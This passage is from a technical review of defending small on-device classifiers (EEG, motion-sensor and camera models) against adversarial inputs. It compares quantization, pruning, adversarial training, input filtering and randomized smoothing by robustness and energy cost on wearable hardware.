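*AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tests models that are closer to wearable applications than image models are. They read electrical brain activity from 22 scalp electrodes and infer which of four movements a person is imagining. Rehman and Shafique ran the same gradient attack on float and 8-bit versions of two small networks, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet, using simulated rounding that still lets the attack compute a gradient. The table compares their results, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005 on the rescaled signals, with those of Huckelberry and colleagues. Both image rows use the stronger gradient attack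 from the CIFAR-10 test.

| Model | Float, clean | Float, attacked | 8-bit, clean | 8-bit, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | 84.8% | 40.2% | 85.3% | 38.0% |
| Visual Wake Words | 86.5% | 74.4% | 86.1% | 75.7% |
| Brain signals, EEGNet | 57.4% | 22.8% | 57.4% | 22.6% |
| Brain signals, ShallowConvNet | 57.7% | 42.4% | 57.6% | 42.1% |

In every row the two versions lose about the same amount. Rehman and Shafique also checked for gradient masking by attacking the 8-bit EEGNet with examples made on the float version. Its accuracy was 22.78%, against 22.57% under the direct attack, so they found no obvious sign of masking. This fits with Costa and Pinto's result, which was affected by masking, because the apparent protection disappeared when Rehman and Shafique kept the gradients usable.

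*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) goes further and asserts that attacks borrowed from a float model often work better on quantized models than on unquantized ones. But borrowed attacks worked about equally well on both in the brain-signal study, and usually somewhat worse on quantized models in Costa and Pinto's.

Rehman and Shafique then ran the 8-bit models on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. The device's predictions matched the simulation's 95–98% of the time, with and without an attack. ShallowConvNet ran 26% faster in 8-bit form and drew 21% less power, but EEGNet took 2.09 times as long to run, apparently because part of the network still ran in floating point and the device had to keep converting between formats. A designer therefore has to measure the savings from quantization on the target chip, because quantization can slow a model down.

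### Does pruning help?

The evidence on pruning is more mixed. After Rehman and Shafique removed half of EEGNet's weights, its accuracy was 58.4% on clean data and 23.6% under attack, much like the original's. Pruning did make attacks developed on another model slightly less effective. For ShallowConvNet, adversarial examples made on the float model did about 90% as much damage to the pruned model as a direct attack, compared with 98% for the 8-bit version. Pruning therefore gives slight protection, and only against attackers who lack the exact model.

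With 70% of its weights removed, EEGNet's accuracy was 26.0% on clean inputs and 24.0% under attack. This small drop isn't evidence of robustness, because the clean accuracy was already close to the 25% expected from guessing among four classes.

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) reports gains in a different setting, controlling simulated robots while an attacker alters their sensor readings. It proves that pruning improves certified robustness, because removing weights lowers a bound on how much a change in the input can alter the output. In experiments with a hopping robot, pruning up to about 40% of the weights increased robustness, but pruning more hurt the robot's normal performance. A walking robot's robustness collapsed beyond 50%. The proof covers only stability, and a classifier must also be accurate. For example, a network with every weight set to zero is stable because it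 always gives the same answer, but it can't classify inputs.

A result in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) matters more to a designer who has already trained a model adversarially. When an adversarially trained image network was pruned and then fine-tuned to recover accuracy, its robustness deteriorated much faster than its clean accuracy, even when the fine-tuning used adversarial examples. A developer who checked only clean accuracy after pruning could ship a model that had lost much of its robustness.

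Whether pruning saves memory and time also depends on its form. Rehman and Shafique set scattered weights to zero, but ordinary software still stores and multiplies those zeros. Removing whole channels or filters does save memory and time, but this kind of pruning damaged the adversarially trained network.

### Patches, natural corruption and hardware noise

The attacks so far make small changes across much of the input. A patch attack makes a large, visible change in one small area, such as a printed sticker in a camera's view. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025) tested patches made on float image models against quantized ones. Its summary gives a success rate above 70% even at 2 bits, but only some models reached that rate. On one ImageNet network, success fell from 99.3% in float to 56.3% at 2 bits. Among 8-bit versions of four CIFAR-10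 networks, it ranged from 41.8% to 84.0%. Quantization weakened some patches considerably, but a sticker that works half the time would still be a serious problem for a doorbell camera.

Results on patches also limit the claim that training-based defenses survive quantization. Guesmi and colleagues trained models on one kind of patch, which cut the success rate of similar 8×8-pixel patches from 88.2% to 40.4% on the float model and from 85.2% to 45.4% on a model quantized after training. Patches made for a different bit width succeeded more often, at 62.1% on the float model and 75.2% on the quantized one. Their defense, QADT-R, varies the bit width and the patches during training and reduces attack success by up to 25% compared with earlier defenses. It also randomly perturbs the gradients, so ruling out gradient masking requires tests with attacks that do not depend on those gradients.

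Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) found in *Recti-Q* that quantization can increase the accuracy a model loses to natural corruption, such as fog, glare or sensor noise not caused by an attacker. Storing the weights of the image model DeiT-small in 4 bits reduced its clean accuracy from 79.9% to 78.9%, but its accuracy on images with severely altered contrast fell from 39.5% to 33.8%. Their method, also called Recti-Q, adds a small correction to the final layer, trained on ordinary images, which raised accuracy on the altered-contrast images to 36.5%. Under random noise, it recovered only about 0.4 of the 4.3 points lost.

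These worst cases come from models with 4-bit rather than 8-bit weights, and at roughly 26 MB the models are far larger than the nRF5340's 1 MB of flash. ResNet-50, the only convolutional network among the four in the study, lost almost nothing, but quantization shrank it by only 7%, so most of it probably stayed in higher precision. That leaves little evidence about the small convolutional networks common in wearables. A designer can test for the problem with little effort by running the float and 8-bit models on the tilted, delayed and noisy windows discussed earlier.

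Hardware noise arises inside the processor rather than in the input. Analog accelerators save energy by calculating with electrical charge or light, which makes their arithmetic slightly noisy and sensitive to temperature. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that adding noise during training was the most effective protection, but only when it resembled the device's own noise. Klein therefore developed a version that varies the noise level during training to cope with changing conditions. An ordinary digital microcontroller doesn't have this problem, because it gives the same output each time it runs the same 8-bit model on the same input. Training a model to tolerate hardware noise does not show that it can resist an attacker.

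### Can compression count as a defense?

Compression should not count as a defense in a wearable's security plan. The strongest argument for counting it is that 8-bit rounding hinders some attackers who can only query the device, as Costa and Pinto's results clearly show. But the Boundary attack succeeded using only final labels, although it made larger alterations, and Huckelberry and colleagues succeeded under similarly restrictive conditions. An attacker who extracts the firmware has the weights and can calculate gradients without the rounding. Protection that works only when the attacker uses an unsuitable method is too weak for a fall detector, even if it requires no extra computation.

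Quantization is still worth using because it saves memory and, on most chips, time and energy. A model can be adversarially trained first and quantized afterward, but its robust accuracy should be measured on the final 8-bit version. Testers should attack that version both directly and with adversarial examples made on the float model, then report the lower accuracy. If the examples from the float model do more damage, gradient masking is probably inflating the accuracy measured under direct attack. Pruning an adversarially trained model requires a complete new robustness test, and a certificate calculated for a float model does not automatically cover its quantized version.

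## How much robustness can be had from training or from cleaning the input?

Adversarial training makes a model considerably harder to fool without adding any computation on the device. In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi et al., 2019), it raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 0% to about 46%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered photos from 95% to 87%. Cleaning the input before classification uses energy on every window, and the evidence that it works is weaker because most tests used attackers who did not know about the cleaning step.

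### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are, on a set of labeled examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead train on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

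Here θ is the model's weights, x an input, y its correct label, L the loss, and S the set of alterations δ that the budget allows. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization.

Finding the inner maximum exactly is too slow for most networks, so the developer approximates it with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the training input.
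2. Run the model forward and backward to find how the loss changes with each input value.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and trim any change that exceeds the budget.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 a total of k times.
5. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered input, using the original label.

In the walking classifier from earlier, the weights' absolute values sum to 50 × 0.2 = 10, so an attacker who shifts every reading by up to ε lowers the score by at most 10ε. The window scored 0.25, so it withstands only shifts smaller than 0.25 / 10 = 0.025 g. Doubling every weight doesn't help, because it doubles both the score and the sum. Training has to find weights that give real walking a higher score without increasing that sum, for example by ignoring readings that barely differ between walking and sitting.

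A developer can include in S any alteration that a program can generate, such as the effect of a tilted strap or a delayed reading, which simple norm limits describe poorly.

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass, and so does the weight update, so training with k attack steps takes about k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. That would be eight times for seven steps. In the CIFAR-10 training times that Shafahi and colleagues list, seven-step training took 6.9 times as long as ordinary training. They also propose a faster method, called "free" training, which uses one backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the input, then updates the weights and input together. It repeats each batch several times and goes through the dataset proportionally fewer times.

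| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 min |
| Adversarial, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 min |
| "Free", 8 repeats | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 min |

All of this computation happens before the product ships, so the imaginary wristband still runs one pass per window. Most of the protection also remained after 8-bit quantization in Costa and Pinto's tests.

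Adversarial training can go wrong in ways that clean accuracy does not reveal. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against a one-step attack with a large budget resisted that attack but had no robustness against PGD. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy can drop sharply late in training. Stopping early helps, so a developer should track accuracy under attack on held-out people throughout training.

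Robustness from adversarial training is still only measured against particular attacks. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against 7-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. They argue that gradient-based attacks are unlikely to do much better than PGD. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, it kept reaching similar loss values. This is good evidence, and Shafahi and colleagues note that adversarial training was among the few defenses that survived when Athalye and colleagues broke a series of others in 2018. But the restarts do not rule out a higher loss that PGD failed to find.

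Attackers do worse without the exact model. Mądry and colleagues tested their robust network on 7-step adversarial examples made on separately trained copies. The network kept 64.2% accuracy when the copy was trained the same way, and 86.0% when the copy had only ordinary training. For a wristband whose firmware nobody has extracted, accuracy under attack may be closer to the second figure.

### Why small models have trouble

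A robust classifier has to separate the boxes of allowed alterations around the data points, whereas a normal one only has to separate the points themselves. A straight line may separate two groups of points but cut through their boxes. The model then needs a more complicated boundary, which takes more capacity.

Mądry and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, starting with a network that had layers of 2 and 4 filters and a layer of 64 units. Ordinary training could make it accurate, but when they trained it against PGD, it gave the same answer for every image. The network has roughly 13,000 weights, more than twice as many as LITEWAY-Light, the smallest activity-recognition network in the earlier tables. The comparison is loose, because classifying motion with a modest budget is easier than classifying digit images with 784 input values and a budget of 30% of the pixel range.

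The more recent *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* likewise describes robust accuracy as much more sensitive to a model's size and design than clean accuracy is. But the training method matters too. In *GRAPE*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start adversarial training with a narrow network and widen it during training, adding channels where the existing ones seem most heavily used. Compared with standard adversarial training of ResNet-18, a common image network, their method raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 51.70% to 56.94%. The final network had about 21% fewer parameters and needed almost the same computation per image.

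A variant that grew into an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 56.52%, so most of the gain came from the training procedure rather than the network's final shape. Some of the gain may not come from growing the network, because Ye and colleagues also added a technique that stabilizes the weights during training. Their "compact" network is still large for a wearable. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so even the reduced version would need almost 9 MB in 8-bit form, and the nRF5340 has 1 MB of flash.

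If a small model cannot learn to be both accurate and robust, the designer may need a larger one, which uses more energy on every window. Doubling the number of channels throughout a convolutional network roughly quadruples its weights and multiplications. The imaginary wristband could handle that, since its daily energy use would rise from 6.9 joules to 28 joules, or 2.1% of the battery. A real band running LITEWAY-Light would go from 2.2% of the battery per day to almost 9%. Moving from LITEWAY-Light to TinyHAR would raise daily use to 17%. This extra energy is easy to overlook because the number of forward passes is still one. Designers can't determine from results on photos which size is enough for motion data, so the practical course is to adversarially train two or three sizes and compare them.

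Distillation may reduce this drawback. The developer adversarially trains a large network on a workstation, then trains a small one to imitate its outputs on clean and attacked inputs. Only the small network goes on the device. *DARD* (2025) reports that this gave small image networks, such as ResNet-18, better robust accuracy than existing robust models of the same design, with nearly the same clean accuracy. However, a robust large network does not always produce a robust small one, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* attempts to explain why. The small networks in these experiments are also many times larger than those that run on microcontrollers.

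### Can noise and masking replace adversarial training?

Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, tried to get robustness from data augmentation, which alters training inputs at random instead of searching for the worst alteration. The tests used the UCR archive, a collection of 128 datasets of single-channel signals. Han placed one of five augmentations in front of the classifier:

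- jitter adds random noise to some of the readings;
- random zeroing sets about half of them to zero;
- segment zeroing blanks out short stretches;
- Gaussian noise disturbs every reading;
- smoothing averages each reading with its neighbors.

With the InceptionTime network, the five augmentations raised training time by 6% to 14.07%. The claim that the defenses need at most 14.07% more computation comes from that upper figure, which does not measure computation on a device. Clean accuracy fell by 1.0 point with smoothing and by 4.4 to 7.1 points with the others. Han did not publish accuracy under attack for each augmentation separately, so it is hard to judge from the small increase in training time whether they are worth using.

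The published robustness results cover two ways of combining the augmentations. The first picks one augmentation at random on each run, which cut clean accuracy from 82.3% to 62.1%. The second trains six networks, one per augmentation and one without any, and averages their outputs. The table compares this ensemble with adversarial training that used 40 PGD steps, again on InceptionTime.

| | Undefended | Adversarial training | Six-network ensemble |
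|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82.3% | 80.7% | 83.9% |
| Under PGD | 43.7% | 53.8% | 55.9% |
| Under BIM (PGD without the random start) | 45.3% | 57.7% | 54.3% |
| Under C&W | 44.6% | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Training time, relative to undefended | 1 | 22 | 6.5 |
| Forward passes per window on the device | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The ensemble beat adversarial training on five of six attacks with InceptionTime and on all six with ResNet18. It took 29.37% as long to train. But much of its lead comes from better accuracy in general, since averaging several networks usually improves accuracy with or without an attacker. Under PGD, the ensemble fell further from its clean accuracy than the adversarially trained network did, by 28.0 points versus 26.9 for InceptionTime and 18.8 versus 15.7 for ResNet18.

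On a wearable, the comparison of resource use reverses. Six passes per window would use 41 joules a day on the hypothetical wristband, or 3.1% of its battery, within the 5% allowance. Six copies of LITEWAY-Light would fit in flash memory but use 13% of the battery, and six copies of CNN-HAR would need about 1.3 MB, more flash than the nRF5340 has. A device that can run six passes could also run one adversarially trained network several times as large, which Han did not test.

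All six attacks (FGSM, BIM, PGD, C&W and two designed for time series, GM and SWAP) were white-box attacks that follow the gradient. Han does not describe any of them as adapted to the random layer. This matters because Han's theoretical argument relies on the attacker computing the gradient with a different random augmentation from the one the model then uses. An attacker who knows this can average the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues also question the common belief that randomness makes adversarial inputs harder to find.

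Image tests suggest how much such averaging can matter. *A Combination of Noise and Bilateral Filters* describes a defense that adds random noise to an image, then smooths it with an edge-preserving filter. Under a standard attack on CIFAR-10, an undefended network had 0.2% accuracy and the defended one had 36.5%. When the attack averaged over the randomness, the defended network's accuracy fell to 18.9%, erasing about half the apparent gain. Han's ensemble might lose more or less, but its accuracy under attack should count as an optimistic estimate until someone runs the adaptive attack.

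### Cleaning the input

Simple filters need little computation. Smoothing a window of 750 readings with a five-point average takes 3,750 multiply-and-add operations. Even at ten clock cycles each, a 128 MHz processor would finish in about 0.3 ms, or 3% of the time the imaginary wristband's forward pass takes.

An attacker who knows about the filter is harder to stop. Suppose an attack shifts readings alternately up and down by 0.03 g. A five-point average reduces each shift to 0.006 g, and the attack probably fails. If the attacker instead shifts ten readings up and the next ten down, most of the change passes through the filter. Smoothing still limits the attacker to slow changes, but those are also the changes that sound and radio interference would most plausibly add to a motion signal. *SymDNN* (2022), which proposes a cleaning method for embedded cameras, notes that adaptive attacks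 had already broken most of the input-processing defenses that need little computation.

*WearGuard* (2025) filters data from wearable motion sensors with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder learns to turn altered windows of data back into clean ones. A second part encourages the classifier to treat neighboring moments consistently and to preserve the relationships between activities. Across several datasets and network designs, the combination recovered over 85% of clean accuracy under four major attacks. For a model with 90% clean accuracy, recovering 85% of that would mean 76.5% accuracy under attack.

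Those results are encouraging and come from the right kind of data, but they are hard to turn into a design decision. The abstract of *WearGuard* calls the autoencoder lightweight but doesn't give its running time, memory or energy use, or state whether the attackers knew about it. By a rough calculation, an autoencoder that needs half as much computation as the classifier would add 3.5 joules a day on the imaginary wristband. One that needs as much computation as the classifier would add 6.9 joules, bringing the total for both to about 1% of the battery. On a real band running LITEWAY-Light, an autoencoder as large as the classifier would raise the daily share of the battery from 2.2% to 4.4%. The autoencoder isn't necessarily smaller than the classifier, because rebuilding a whole window takes more output values than naming an activity.

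A small cleaning network can still require a lot of computation, as an older camera defense illustrates. *Super-Efficient Super Resolution for Fast Adversarial Defense at the Edge* (2021), by Bhardwaj, Gope and colleagues at the chip designer Arm, describes a defense that compresses and denoises an image, doubles its width and height with a super-resolution network (which fills in plausible detail), and classifies the enlarged image. The rebuilt detail is meant to look like that of natural photos and replace the attacker's changes.

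In the experiments, a tiny super-resolution network worked as well as a huge one. With MobileNet-V2 as the classifier, accuracy under PGD rose from 6.0% to 34.7% with a network of 10,600 parameters, and to 32.5% with one of 42 million. Enlarging the image without a network gave 15.9%. The larger image raised the classifier's work from 300 million to 2.1 billion multiply-and-add operations, and the super-resolution network added another 0.95 billion. Together they need about ten times as much computation as the undefended classifier, which exceeds the wristband's allowance of nine classifier passes.

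Bhardwaj and colleagues estimated a total of 66 ms per image on the Ethos-U55, a small accelerator designed to work alongside a microcontroller. That could suit a powered doorbell camera. However, they assume the attacker knows the classifier but not the super-resolution network, which is no longer true once someone extracts the firmware.

### Do filters work on networks built for small devices?

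Researchers developed many cleaning methods on large image networks, while small cameras often use depthwise-separable networks, which filter each channel separately and then mix the channels. With 64 input and 64 output channels, a normal 3×3 layer has 36,864 weights and the separable version has 4,672.

Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) tested whether the methods carry over in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*. They attacked 500 images that three networks had all classified correctly, then applied blurring, JPEG compression, median filtering, color-depth reduction, resizing, or blurring followed by JPEG compression. The table gives the share of attacked images that the best of these methods returned to the correct classification at the smallest of four attack budgets.

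| Network | Type | Parameters | Best recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Residual | 25.6 million | 52.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | Depthwise-separable | 3.4 million | 26.0% |
| EfficientNetB0 | Depthwise-separable | 5.3 million | 0.6% |

At larger budgets, recovery on MobileNetV2 stayed below 9%. These poor results are more relevant than those at the smallest budget, which is unrealistic for an ordinary camera image. That budget allows a change of 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, about an eighth of the step between brightness levels in an 8-bit image, which cannot store such a small change.

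The near-total failure on EfficientNetB0 needs checking before anyone relies on it. A standard measure of image difference gave the same value for this network under every attack and filter, equivalent to a typical difference of 59% of the full pixel range. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal input scaling and exclude EfficientNetB0 from their image-quality comparison, but they keep its recovery figures. If the scaling problem also affected the images that reached the network, those figures would be wrong too.

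Without EfficientNetB0, the evidence that the separable design causes the failure is fairly weak, because ResNet50 is also more than seven times as large as MobileNetV2. Results for Arm's super-resolution defense still support the practical warning, since accuracy under PGD was 34.7% for MobileNetV2 and 49.7% for ResNet50. Two kinds of cleaning therefore helped the smaller network less, whether because of its design or its size.

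Mukta and colleagues used only FGSM, a one-step attack, and argue that any stronger attack would make recovery worse. That is likely if the attacker takes the filter into account, but it isn't always true. In tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, MobileNet-V2's accuracy after cleaning was 19.6% under FGSM and 34.7% under PGD, although PGD is normally the stronger attack. PGD tunes its changes closely to one network, which may make them easier to disrupt than FGSM's cruder changes.

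The filters that Mukta and colleagues timed took 0.02 to 0.74 ms per image on an ordinary processor, compared with 390 to 844 ms for classification, so running time was not the obstacle. They suggest using the filters to flag attacks instead of cleaning the input, a detection method covered later.

### Are training-based defenses the best choice for microcontrollers?

*TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of machine learning on microcontrollers, recommends training-based defenses because developers can apply them before deployment and they do not drain the device's power. It warns that color reduction and smoothing can be computationally demanding on chips without hardware for signal processing or floating-point arithmetic, and it rules out Pixel Defend because that method needs a second neural network.

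The advice is sound for limiting demands on the device, because adversarial training adds no computation or memory use to a given network, and no cleaning method can add less. If the network has to grow to stay accurate, though, the added size may use more energy than a simple filter would. The objection to a second network is too broad, because a small autoencoder may fit on a device that cannot hold Pixel Defend's 2 million parameters. The survey leaves open how much delay and power input cleaning would add on different microcontrollers.

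Training and cleaning can also be combined. *A Combination of Noise and Bilateral Filters* added its noise and filter to adversarial training, and the resulting model ranked second against AutoAttack on RobustBench, a public comparison of image defenses, with half as many parameters as the leading models. A designer whose device has energy to spare could try a similar combination on motion data, provided that the test attack runs through the filter and averages over any randomness.

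Adversarial training is the sensible first choice for a wristband that can run only one or two passes. But proving that a particular reading of a fall is safe from every alteration within the perturbation budget requires a certificate, however high the model's robust accuracy.

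## What does a guarantee from randomized smoothing cost on a small device?

Randomized smoothing can prove robustness for almost any classifier, including networks of any size or design. The device classifies many noisy copies of each input, takes a vote, and uses the size of the majority to calculate a certified radius. The method needs a lot of copies, but the imaginary wristband can run only nine passes per window, which is too few to certify any radius at the usual confidence level.

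### How a vote becomes a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify an input as follows:

1. Make some noisy copies of the window by adding an independent random number to every reading, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with standard deviation σ. Classify the copies and note the most common answer.
2. Make n fresh noisy copies, classify them, and count how many give that answer.
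3. From the count, compute p, a lower confidence bound on the probability that the model gives this answer on a random noisy copy.
4. If p is above one half, return the answer with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p), measured in the ℓ2 norm. Otherwise abstain.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The second step needs fresh noisy copies because using the same votes to pick the winning class and measure its lead would exaggerate the lead.

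We can apply the formula to the 50-reading walking classifier from earlier, which gives a window of real walking a score of 0.25. Noise with σ = 0.1 g shifts the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.2 × √50, or 0.141, so the score stays positive with probability Φ(0.25/0.141), about 96.1%. With the exact value of this probability, the formula gives a radius of 0.177 g. This is correct because the smallest even shift that changes the classification is 0.025 g per reading, which has an ℓ2 size of 0.177 g. A device that estimates the probability by counting votes must use a more cautious value, p. With 96 of 100 votes, p is 0.860 and the radius is 0.108 g. With 961 of 1,000 votes, the radius is 0.154 g.

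The proof is based on the worst model that could have produced the votes. An alteration of ℓ2 size d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, and the worst model is the one that misclassifies the most copies after this shift. Cohen and colleagues use an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to show that this model has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. The cloud is a bell curve along the direction of the shift, so the share of correct votes falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This share stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The walking classifier has a flat boundary, which is why its certificate matched the true distance. A network with a curved boundary may be safe well beyond its certified radius.

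The proof requires no other assumptions about the model, so a developer can smooth the final 8-bit network directly, and the certificate applies to that network rather than to the floating-point version it came from.

The failure probability α is the chance that unlucky noise makes the device certify too large a radius. At the usual α of 0.001, a wristband that certified all 34,560 windows in a day could do this for as many as 35 of them, though those windows would not necessarily be misclassified or under attack. A stricter α needs few extra passes when n is large. Reducing α to one in a million lowers the largest possible radius from 2.46σ to 2.21σ with 1,000 votes, and from 1.50σ to 1.13σ with 100.

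### How many passes does a radius need?

In the best case, all n votes agree. If the true probability of the winning answer were below α^(1/n), a unanimous vote would have a probability below α, so the lower confidence bound is p = α^(1/n). The table applies this bound to the wristband with α = 0.001 and doesn't count the passes used to pick the candidate answer.

| Passes per window | Largest certified radius | Time per window | Energy per day |
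|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003σ | 0.1 s | 5.2% of the battery |
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1 s | 52% of the battery |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 10 s | 5.2 batteries |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 100 s | 52 batteries |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 17 min | 519 batteries |

Nine passes are too few because a model that chose at random between two classes would pick a particular class all nine times with probability 1/512, which is more than 0.001. Solving the formula for the number of passes gives the minimum for a radius R, n ≥ ln α / ln Φ(R/σ). A radius of 0.5σ needs at least 19 passes, σ needs 40, 2σ needs 301 and 3σ needs 5,114. Forty passes would use 21% of the wristband's battery a day.

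The results are worse on real hardware. Based on the microcontroller figures given earlier for LITEWAY-Light, 100 passes would take 3.3 seconds, longer than the 2.5-second window, and use 2.2 batteries a day.

Most windows will not get a unanimous vote. If 95% of the copies agree, the radius is 1.01σ with 100 copies, about 1.44σ with 1,000 and 1.62σ with 100,000, and it cannot exceed 1.645σ with any number. The 100,000 copies that researchers commonly use are therefore worthwhile mainly for windows on which the model is almost always right under noise. For other windows, a few hundred copies give most of the radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives an approximate formula for how the radius shrinks as the number of copies falls.

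A designer can also use fewer passes by adding more noise. Certifying against the earlier attack on the walking classifier, which had an ℓ2 size of 0.21 g, requires a σ of at least 0.056 g with 100,000 unanimous passes, 0.086 g with 1,000 and 0.14 g with 100. The last figure is nearly half the 0.3 g amplitude of the walking wave.

### What does the noise do to accuracy?

The noise that hides an attacker's changes also hides some of the signal. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos, the clean accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers fell from 67% to 57% to 44% as the noise level σ rose from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1.0. Certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and only 12% at a radius of 3.0 with σ = 1.0.

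Sensor signals vary a lot in how much noise they tolerate. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested smoothing on six datasets from the UCR archive. The table shows the results with a single InceptionTime network on CricketX (motion data, 12 classes) and ChlorineConcentration (chemical sensor data, three classes).

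| σ | CricketX accuracy | CricketX average radius | Chlorine accuracy | Chlorine average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.3% | 0.230 | 82.1% | 0.144 |
| 0.4 | 83.1% | 0.814 | 59.5% | 0.243 |
| 0.8 | 82.3% | 1.463 | 56.1% | 0.816 |
| 1.6 | 78.5% | 2.078 | 54.8% | 3.228 |

The motion results are encouraging for wearables, because the average radius grew ninefold while accuracy fell by only 4 points. A radius of 2.078 allows a change of 0.12 in each of the 300 readings in a CricketX series, if the change is spread evenly. The chlorine results suggest caution about average radii, because every method and network that Dong and colleagues tried at σ = 1.6 scored between 53.7% and 55.1%. The networks may have been giving nearly the same answer to every input, which would make their answers very stable but of little use.

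The developer also has to train the model on noisy data, using the same σ as the device. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, trained an 8-bit network on CIFAR-10 photos with σ = 0.25. It had 61% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25, but only 31% when they certified it with σ = 0.5. Adversarial training does not replace training on noisy data. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *ARQ*, smoothed an 8-bit network from a compression method designed for robustness against known attacks. Its average certified radius was 0.031, compared with 0.432 for a network prepared for smoothing, because it could hardly classify noisy photos. An adversarially trained wristband model would therefore need retraining before the developer could smooth it.

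### Predicting takes fewer passes than certifying

A device may need only the smoothed classifier's answer, without a certified radius. Cohen and colleagues give a separate procedure for this, which classifies noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer if it beats the runner-up by a statistically significant margin. Otherwise, it abstains. The probability that it returns a different answer from the one infinitely many copies would give is at most α.

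On ImageNet, predicting with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds on a graphics processor, while certifying with 100,000 took 110 seconds. The procedure abstains more often when it uses fewer copies. It abstained on 12% of photos with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. With the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network of Lin and colleagues, it abstained on 15% of images with 100 copies and 5% with 1,000.

Prediction is nearly practical on the wristband. The test needs at least 11 unanimous votes at α = 0.001, which would use 5.7% of the battery a day, and at least eight at α = 0.01. Any window with a dissenting vote would need more.

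The developer can certify the test windows in advance on a workstation, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. This gives the certified accuracy for people like those in the test set, but it doesn't show whether the wearer's current window is protected. The wristband also still has to classify noisy copies of each window and take a vote, because the certificate doesn't cover a single noise-free pass.

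Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could also exploit abstention by altering an input, even within the certified radius, until the votes are almost tied and the procedure abstains most of the time. A fall detector that raises no alarm when it abstains would then miss the fall. The designer could treat an abstention as a possible fall, but that would increase false alarms.

### Does integer arithmetic make smoothing affordable?

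Standard smoothing uses floating-point noise, which some small processors cannot handle efficiently. Lin and colleagues replaced this noise with discrete Gaussian noise, which takes only values on a grid, such as whole numbers, with probabilities proportional to exp(−k²/2σ²). The network runs in 8-bit form and a lookup table replaces the calculation of Φ⁻¹, so the whole procedure uses integers.

On a desktop processor, the integer version certified a CIFAR-10 photo in 55.8 seconds, compared with 194.4 for the float version. A larger Caltech-101 photo took 29.5 seconds, compared with 159.9. Lin and colleagues summarize this as a four- to fivefold speedup. On an iPhone 11, the float version needed more than 8 minutes for one CIFAR-10 photo. At a radius of 0.25, the integer version's certified accuracy was 61%, compared with 62% for the float version, when the noise level σ was 0.25, and 35%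 compared with 39% when σ was 1.

The speedup makes each pass faster but doesn't reduce the number of passes. Microcontroller models usually run in 8-bit form, and when they do, the time and energy per pass already include most of the saving. The wristband would still need the energy of 5.2 full batteries a day for 1,000 passes.

The integer proof also has a gap. Continuous Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so a single function Φ works for every possible alteration. Discrete noise lies on a grid and lacks this symmetry, but Lin and colleagues still use one table for all directions. When σ equals one grid step, the noise has a 69.9% chance of having no positive component along a single reading's axis, but a 64.1% chance along the diagonal between two readings. The difference shrinks as the grid gets finer. For an accelerometer with steps of 1/64 g and a σ of 0.1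 g, the figures are 53.1% and 52.2%. The certificates are therefore close but not exact, and Voráček and Hein (2022) also call them approximate in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*.

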